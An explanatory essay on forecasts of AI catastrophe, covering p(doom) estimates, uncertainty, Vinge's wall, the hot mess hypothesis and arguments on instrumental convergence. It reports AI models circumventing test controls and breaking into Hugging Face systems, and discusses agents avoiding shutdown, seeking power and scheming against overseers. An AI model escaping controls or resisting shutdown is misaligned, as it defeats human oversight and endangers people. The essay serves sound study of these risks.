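# Forecasting the risks of advanced AI and the limits of what such forecasts can know

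## What a forecast of AI catastrophe claims

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a claim about whether, how soon and with what probability artificial intelligence will harm humanity beyond recovery. Most of these forecasts concern a kind of system that nobody has built yet. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish them, often as a single percentage called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The published figures cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

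### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts, along with one from their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many commentators saw Hubinger's reply, posted weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a communications blunder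 or fear marketing.

Some reporters altered the claim. The Canadian site l-express.ca credited the 10% to Coxon, whose post contained no percentage. The headline of Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave a year that fits Coxon's "end of the decade" but not Hubinger's "next decade", which runs to 2036. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that Hubinger spoke for himself, not for Anthropic, and that he later called the risk from present models low. A BBC report on MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how the deaths would happen.

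The next day the BBC's Newsnight put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. But he also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked figures of this sort on a podcast some weeks later: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). That is a fair answer to Huang, who had put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero, but the objection also applies to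 Hinton's own number.

### Event, date and condition

A *superintelligence*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse and systemic risks. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. Systemic risks arise as AI becomes part of economies and institutions, without any single actor intending the result.

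An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as lasting disempowerment. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population or more, from which humanity can recover. A disaster that killed a billion people would therefore be catastrophic but not existential if humanity could recover. A regime that people could never remove could be existential even if it killed nobody.

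A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, but people use the term to mean different things. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists some of its possible meanings: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks), or that we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. Someone could consistently give these quite different probabilities.

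The period a forecast covers can make a large difference. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) reported that in December 2024 Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% over three decades would be about 3.5% per decade, because 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 is about 0.90, and 20% would be about 7% per decade. Hubinger's 10% in one decade would come to 27% over three. A constant rate is surely wrong, because the danger depends on when, if ever, someone builds a superintelligence. But the calculation shows that when Hinton called 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" in 2026, he was accepting a much higher risk than the low end of his earlier range, although both figures were 10%.

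His quarrel with Huang has a similar flaw. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* sets Huang's 0% for the destruction of the world by 2030 against Hinton's 10% to 20% for "catastrophic harm". A person could accept both, by expecting nothing of the kind before 2030 and a serious risk over the thirty years after it. (Whether Hinton or Huang would accept the other's number on the other's terms is a separate matter, and probably neither would.)

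Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, took more care than most over the labels. His estimates from 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out, include:

- a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
- a 22% chance of an AI takeover;
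- a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building such AI.

Any of Christiano's three estimates could be called his p(doom). They also overlap, which a single figure would not show. Of the 20 percentage points for mass death, 11 come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. Since takeover has 22 points in all, Christiano thought it about as likely as not that most people would survive one, at least for those ten years. His forecast period starts when someone builds the powerful AI, whereas Hubinger's started in September 2026. Converting one kind of estimate into the other requires a separate forecast of when that AI will arrive.

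### Kinds of claim

The statements in the dispute also differ in what would count against them.

Huang's 0% is a *prediction* that AI will not destroy the world by 2030, and it will be wrong if AI does so. Hubinger's is a *probability forecast*, which is harder to fault. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute it, because he implied that survival was the more likely outcome. One can grade such forecasts only in large numbers, and only if the forecaster has defined the event and set a deadline. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock demanded both of experts after finding that many of their forecasts were vague. Harford adds that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is the death of everyone.

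A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. Christiano made one in September 2026, without a number: if "we" build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control over it. Conditional forecasts matter because they are what unconditional ones are made of. Write S for "someone builds a superintelligence within the decade" and D for "AI kills everyone within the decade". Then

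P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

If the last term is set to zero for simplicity, two people can give the same forecast while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One might give it a 20% chance of being built and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it is, for a total risk of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. Another might put those chances at 80% and 12.5%, which also gives 10%. If a company announced that it had built a superintelligence, the first person would raise their forecast to 50% and the second to 12.5%.

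Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes a related complaint in a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He argues that the useful figure is "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given some course of action. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A commenter on that post replied that anyone who works on preventing a takeover still needs rough probabilities. The commenter described thinking constantly about the risk if AI systems scheme against their overseers, if they don't, and if a leading company has a three-year lead over its rivals. These are also conditional forecasts, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to combine them into one number.

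A *scenario* is a connected account of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month narrative of progress towards superintelligence, is the best-known AI example, and Grey and Segerie include it among their forecasting scenarios. A scenario's author need not think it likely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 17%, and each added detail lowers that further. Even an unlikely scenario can help planners consider what form the future might take. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about the form it would take, which turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Even an accurate forecast of demand might not have helped the company sell mainframes.

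The last kind is the *possibility claim*. Coxon's sentence is an example, though strictly it is about other people's beliefs, since it says that those who build AI believe it *could* kill everyone. "Could" is compatible with a probability of nine in ten or one in a million. A possibility claim is therefore easy to defend, but a listener can learn little from it about what to do. Christiano moves within two sentences from a conditional forecast that humans will lose control to a possibility claim that "most people could die" if they do.

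Hinton's number may be closer to this last kind than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he told the Guardian in an October 2026 interview that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and compared it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing it had a 10% chance of overturning. If so, the percentage means "too likely to ignore", and arguing over whether 10% should be 6% misses his point. But people still use the number in calculations, and he has little reason to object when he chose to give one.

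### What the probability reports

Three quite different things can stand behind "10%".

The probability can be an *observed frequency*. If evaluators run an AI agent 500 times in a sealed test environment and it breaks out in 50 of the runs, its observed breakout rate in that test is 10%. Applying that rate to other agents or to the world outside the test requires further argument.

A forecast can be the *output of a model*, a calculation that turns assumptions into a probability. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of machine learning, gave a simple example in 2023 when he told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning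 must have lowered the figure. Models are attractive because critics can identify which step they dispute, but the result is only as good as the assumptions.

The probability can also be a *credence*, a degree of belief, whether or not it is based on a frequency. Hinton has said that his figure is of this sort. He told CNN, in a remark quoted by Scribner, that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In a 2024 session with the AI evaluation group METR, he gave two figures, above 50% on his own impression and 10% to 20% after allowing for others' views. Only the lower figure became famous, but neither is a mistake, since they answer different questions.

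Credences are open to criticism. They must at least be consistent with one another, so nobody may think extinction by 2030 likelier than extinction by 2036, or extinction likelier than existential catastrophe, of which it is one form. The usual further test is a bet, in which a person with a credence of 10% should be content to risk one pound to win nine. This test fails for extinction because nobody who bet on it could collect. Hinton's remark about 1% raises a harder problem. If nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, it is not obvious how he can know that 1% is a foolish one. He might mean that the evidence supports a vague range that lies entirely above 1%. That position is coherent, but it is already a claim about the evidence and needs a defence.

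The press comparison with aircraft treats these meanings as the same. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Readers would expect such an announcement to rest on flight records and engineering models. Axios concedes in the same article that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The comparison may still be a sound guide to what a prudent person should do at 10%, but it wrongly implies that the AI figure rests on similar evidence.

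### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

How well a probability can be supported depends on what is known about the possible outcomes, and that knowledge differs for a die, a new drug and a technology that nobody has invented.

A gambler rolling a fair die knows the six possible outcomes and the chance of each. Economists call this *risk*, following Frank Knight, who distinguished it from uncertainty in 1921. The makers of a drug that no human has yet taken can list the results that matter, such as recovery, no effect or liver damage, but have no grounded probabilities for them. This is *Knightian uncertainty*. A trial can turn it into something closer to risk. If 300 patients take the drug and none suffers liver damage, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

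For the technology that nobody has invented, forecasters lack even a list of possible outcomes. People in this state of *unawareness* cannot give a probability to an outcome they have not thought of. The mainframe planners were partly in this position, because even a precise estimate of total demand would not have put the game console on their list. The drug's makers may be in it too, if the drug has a side effect that nobody thought to look for, so a single problem can involve more than one of these states.

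A forecast such as "All humans are dead by 2036" has only two possible outcomes, true or false, but nobody can list all the ways that humanity might die out or be saved. Hinton named engineered viruses and cyberattacks to the BBC, then spoke of "countless other ways". A forecaster who adds up only the routes to disaster that come to mind will miss some and may put the probability too low, but may also put it too high by overlooking defences that people have yet to devise. These errors won't necessarily cancel out.

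A forecast is *speculative* to the extent that it lacks three supports: past cases to count, an accepted theory to calculate from, and an early check, meaning a result before the event that would show whether the forecaster is on the right track. Neither an asteroid nor a superintelligence has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers can date craters, track orbits and use an accepted theory of motion. Forecasts of extinction by superintelligence have much less support of each kind, though smaller disasters can serve as partial checks. Tetlock's current project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, therefore has AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. In July 2026 OpenAI's models circumvented their controls during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hinton cites the episode as something people had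 dismissed as fantasy a few years before. It provided a check on the once speculative forecast that agents would escape from tests, but how far a break-in by present agents bears on the conduct of a superintelligence is open to dispute.

A reader deciding whether to believe Hubinger's sentence faces three questions. The first is whether anything can be known in advance about the motives of a superintelligence, since Hubinger fears a future system that would act against its makers. The second is whether anyone can justify a probability for an event without precedent, since he gave one. The third is what standard an estimate must meet before people act on it when the event may be improbable but the loss would be immense, since he and Hinton think even a modest probability is alarming when everyone's life is at stake.

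## Whether a mind more capable than ours can be predicted

Hubinger fears a system that would be motivated to act against its makers. According to an old argument, nobody can predict this, because predicting what a smarter agent will do requires being as smart as the agent. The argument applies equally to optimists, since anyone who is sure that a superintelligence would be kind is also predicting its conduct.

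### Vinge's wall

The argument that we cannot predict a mind more capable than ours is usually named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He called this a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel its effect. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. Vinge had faced the same problem when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

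Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt to problems little faster than natural selection works, while humans can imagine "what if" scenarios and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a superhuman mind would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond the lower animals, and would differ from a human mind in more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

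The claim that one would have to be as smart is not in his essay. Yudkowsky states it in his article *Vingean uncertainty*, under the name "Vinge's Principle". Premise by premise, the full argument for unpredictability runs:

1. A superintelligence will find better actions than any human could find.
2. To predict exactly which action it will take, a person must be able to find that action too.
3. Anyone who could do this reliably could take the same actions, and would perform as well as the superintelligence.
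4. No human performs that well.
5. So no human can reliably predict its exact actions.
6. So no human can know anything useful about what it will do.

The argument that we cannot predict a more capable mind is nearly sound for exact actions. The exceptions are domains so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. Yampolskiy (2019) even claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

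But the last step does not follow, because a person can know something useful about an agent without predicting its exact actions. Yampolskiy must accept this, since he puts the chance of doom at 99.99%.

Vinge seems to have thought so too. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his thesis on an email list, he reduced it to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. The second claim is much weaker than saying that such progress would be unknowable. Vinge also admitted to speculating about what would follow, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so", and ranked several outcomes by likelihood.

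In the same debate, Hal Finney argued from the animal analogy that humans might nonetheless foresee a few simple things about a superintelligence. Insects understand nothing about human society, but butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have benefited from living with us. Their instincts contain a crude model of human behaviour that is accurate enough for their purposes. This is a good argument against the claim that we can predict nothing, but natural selection shaped the butterfly's instinct over countless encounters with large animals, and nobody has encountered a superintelligence.

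### What a weak chess player can foresee

The standard reply to Vinge uses the example of chess. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its every move, because if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they still knew that it would pick moves that led towards winning.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a superintelligent planner's plans may be very hard to predict, but that some properties of the outcome become easier to predict as the planner gets more powerful. In their chess example, a beginner playing against a program with enormous computing power can be almost certain of losing without having any idea where its knight will go next. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport cannot predict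 the turns but is confident enough that they will arrive to get into the car.

Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state of mind, in which we are less confident about the actions but more confident about the result. To show that it is more than ordinary ignorance, he compares the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% probability. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities, and on every later turn it does the same with whatever probabilities the spectator would then give Deep Blue's moves. The spectator therefore gives both players' moves the same probabilities at each turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A very odd move by Deep Blue suggests that the spectator missed something, while an odd move by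 RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator's confidence about the result comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves to win, rather than from the probabilities of individual moves.

The reply depends on knowing the system's goal, because greater capability makes the outcome more predictable only to people who know that goal. Suppose someone reverses Deep Blue's evaluation of positions, so that it searches just as deeply for ways to get itself checkmated. A spectator who doesn't know about the change will confidently predict a win, and the better the program searches, the more reliably the spectator will be wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explicitly limit their claim to a capable system "pursuing some fixed goal".

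Chess is a favourable example in two other ways. First, a novice can put firm limits on what the program might do. Yudkowsky (2015) remarks in *Cognitive uncontainability* that the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A system that outperforms people in virtually all domains has no such obvious limits. Second, only the result matters in chess, whereas in the world it also matters how a system achieves its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a hypothetical system with the laudable goal of curing cancer, which might kidnap people as test subjects. Someone who knew its goal could predict that it would find a cure without foreseeing the kidnappings.

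### When to treat a machine as wanting something

When we say that Deep Blue "tries to win", we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett used a chess computer as his example. One could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming it functions as intended (the design stance), but for a good chess computer both methods are far too slow. It is easier to ask what the computer ought to believe, given the position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then to assume that it will act rationally.

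But people can tell such stories about nearly anything. Dennett's example was a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. The description is harmless but useless, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put. Dennett considers the stance legitimate when it yields reliable predictions that we could not get more easily another way. This holds even if the system is a machine and we doubt whether it has feelings.

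The stance passes easily when applied to Deep Blue, because the programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose moves and could confirm from hundreds of games that it played accordingly. The engineers of a modern language model instead choose a training objective, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on it. This does not settle what the finished model pursues in situations that training did not cover. To ascribe a goal to the model, researchers have to watch what it does in some settings and check whether the supposed goal predicts what it does in others.

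Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forecasters have no behavior to observe. They can still predict what a system would do if it had particular goals and beliefs, but they can't use this method to find out which goals and beliefs it would have. The method also assumes that the system would be rational enough for its actions to fit some consistent set of goals, and not everyone accepts that a superintelligence would be.

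### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should be harder for smarter systems to satisfy because they are more complex. If he is right, an observer could know what a superintelligence was meant to do and still fail to predict the outcome.

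His first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The entities that ranked as smarter tended to rank as less coherent. The survey measured the impressions of eleven people, and the coherence question combined how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with how little the entity undermines itself. A large company, for example, has more goals than a thermostat but does not necessarily undermine itself.

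Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure incoherence directly. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.) They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

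One of the tasks was SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Each model made 30 attempts per problem, and unit tests checked the code. If a model's code passes a certain test in 15 of the 30 attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.5. The error is also 0.5, made up of 0.25 from bias², which is (1 − 0.5)², and 0.25 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. If the code fails every time, the error is all bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If it fails in only 3 attempts, the error is 0.1, the variance is 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.9. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that rarely fails will look incoherent just because of how the measure is calculated.

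The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by mid-2025. The tests were SWE-bench, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about the models' own safety-related behaviour, such as whether they would accept a change in their training objective. In every test, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

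The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were slightly less coherent, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

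Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

Critics on the forum LessWrong challenged almost every step from the data to that conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost wholly incoherent. That score doesn't make the second model safe, since it nearly always produces the intended result. He also disputes the emphasis on size, noting that incoherence fell as Google's Gemma 3 models grew in four of five groups of questions. The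 researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing label for their measure and that some of their writing overstated what it implied for superintelligence, but they stood by the finding about length.

Even that finding has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than the model. Another commenter noted that inconsistency is sometimes good strategy, as when a skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably and still wins.

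Whether an incoherent system would be weak matters more for forecasts of catastrophe. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with 20 times a person's capability that wasted three quarters of it would still have five times what the person has. The experiments also needed tasks with a known right answer, so they can show how models miss a given target but not what target a superintelligence would have. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train models on a badly chosen objective, most errors of very capable models would come to result from consistently pursuing it. In that case the chess reply applies again, and forecasters need to know the model's goal.

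### Bostrom's three routes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested three ways to predict something about a superintelligence's motives without being as smart as it is.

If programmers can design a system that stably pursues the goal they choose, a forecaster can predict what it will pursue, perhaps before it exists. The forecaster must then know who will build it and what they will want, and must have grounds to believe that they can give it that goal and that the goal will not change later. Knowing what a company intends its system to do is relatively easy. Hubinger and his critics disagree mostly about whether the company will succeed.

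A digital mind made from a human template might inherit human motives. Bostrom was thinking mainly of brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Predicting such a mind's behavior from its inherited motives would require knowledge of the template and some assurance that the motives would survive both the copying and any later enhancement. Vinge questioned whether they would survive enhancement, asking "what fellow-feeling" a mind could have with its original self once it had grown vastly beyond it. He also didn't find human inheritance especially reassuring, because he thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

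*Convergent instrumental reasons.* Some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for so many ends that we might expect a capable agent to seek them whatever its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. This way of predicting requires the least knowledge of the final goal, but it still assumes that the system has goals and reasons well about how to reach them. The hot mess hypothesis casts doubt on that assumption. Bostrom added that a superintelligence might discover instrumental reasons that no human has thought of, which would make it harder to predict.

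### Human minds and human text

A forecaster who lacks the knowledge these routes require is likely to fill the gap with human psychology. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of this *anthropomorphism* is the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had unknowingly given the alien a human male's taste in women. Bostrom made a similar point about how little variety we are used to in minds. He would count the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as virtual clones in the space of all possible minds, though they seem about as different as two people can be.

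The warning applies to hopes as well as fears. An AI that resents its servitude or feels grateful to its creators is a human character. The intentional stance doesn't require assuming such feelings, so one can ascribe to Deep Blue the goal of winning without supposing that it would enjoy beating Kasparov.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom issued these warnings before large language models existed, and these models complicate the warnings. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an immense body of mostly human writing. To predict well, the model has to capture a great deal about how people reason and what they want. Bostrom's inheritance route may therefore apply to these models, even though they are not copies of a brain and he did not have them in mind. It could also be a mistake to assume that such a system is as alien as a creature from another planet.

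It is less clear what a language model inherits from human writing, which contains saints, swindlers and many fictional robots that turn on their makers. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that language models seem able to act like different characters, some more goal-directed than others, depending on the prompt. This suggests that they have a range of human motives, and knowing the range does not tell a forecaster which motives would govern a superintelligence. Developers also train the models further by rewarding success at tasks, which can favour whatever succeeds, human-like or not. Anyone who predicts a superintelligence's motives from human text therefore assumes that it will descend from a language model and that the human traits will survive the training that makes it superhuman.

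## Whether goals can be inferred from rationality alone

Bostrom gives three ways to predict a superintelligence. The one based on convergent instrumental reasons would be the most useful if it worked, because it assumes little more than that the system is rational, meaning good at choosing means to its ends.

### Almost any goal

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. His examples are superintelligences that want only to make paperclips, count grains of sand or calculate the decimals of pi.

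The case for the thesis is simple if intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. A program that can search for ways to bring something about can usually search just as well for ways to prevent it. The reversed Deep Blue, for example, searches for ways to get itself checkmated. David Hume similarly thought that people cannot work out what to want by reason alone.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* describes an influential but controversial argument by Christine Korsgaard. She holds that every rational agent has reason to value its own capacity for having goals, and she tries to derive a commitment to morality from that. If she is right, a paperclip maker with no moral commitments could not be fully rational.

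But even if Korsgaard is wrong, the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely. A system that engineers have trained for years to deliver milk may be far more likely to have that goal than the goal of reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron, although both are compatible with great intelligence.

### Useful means and likely actions

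The orthogonality thesis gives a forecaster very little basis for predicting an agent's final goals, but Bostrom argues that some of the means it will pursue are predictable. His *instrumental convergence thesis*, from the same paper, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". He means staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own cognition, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for the first of these by pointing out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

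Bostrom infers what agents are likely to do from what would be useful to them. He writes that certain means are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. The part before "implying" is the *usefulness claim*, and the part after it is the *pursuit claim*, which a forecast of catastrophe requires.

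Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the inference fails because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would probably fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

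One might answer that getting money and power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be minor is already assuming something about its desires. He is right about time and effort, which matter only to an agent that minds using them. His reply is less convincing about the risk of failure, which should fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

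Even the pursuit claim is too weak to support a forecast of extinction, because it leaves open how much of a useful thing the agent will pursue. Thorstad points out that nearly everyone pursues money, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Most people would turn down world domination if offered it. The forecaster needs the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good argument for that claim.

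Some writers try to simplify the question by appealing to the definition of power. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a well-known analysis of the risk that AI systems will seek power, says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Gallow accepts this if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. But free birthday candles are also useful in that sense, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them.

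### Counting goals

A better argument would start with agents whose goals are unknown and prove something about what most of them would do. Alexander Turner and his co-authors published a theorem of this kind in 2021. Several later writers have extended it, and Thorstad presents it in detail.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to press a switch. Pressing it shuts the agent down for good, in a state called Off. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can later settle in either of two other states, Red or Green. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, we draw a value for each state independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each state then has a one in three chance of getting the highest value. The agent should press the switch only if Off has the highest value, so in two cases out of three it does better to leave the switch alone.

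The same reasoning works for any number of states. If leaving the switch alone keeps n states open, then n of the n + 1 values belong to states the agent can still reach, and leaving the switch alone is best in n/(n + 1) of cases. That share is 91% for ten states and 99% for ninety-nine, so even an agent that neither knows about death nor fears it would usually avoid the switch.

Turner and his co-authors define the power of a position as the value an agent could expect to reach from there by acting as well as possible, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Off is worth 0.5 on average, while the better of Red and Green is worth about 0.67. By this measure, an agent that leaves the switch alone has more power.

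Their theorem covers any distribution of values, not just the convenient one assumed in the example, but its conclusion is weaker. It only compares different ways of assigning the same values to the states. A goal that gives Off a value of 3, Red 2 and Green 1 favours pressing the switch, but if the values of Off and Red are swapped, the agent should leave it alone. The same swap changes the best choice for every goal that ranks Off highest. Other goals, such as one that gives Off 1, Red 2 and Green 3, favour leaving the switch alone both before and after the swap. So among all the ways of assigning the same values, those that favour pressing the switch can never be the majority.

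In general, if one choice leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of every future the other choice leads to, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as the smaller one. Models of this type often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so shutdown leads to about the smallest possible set of futures. Turner and his co-authors concluded that agents that plan optimally would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

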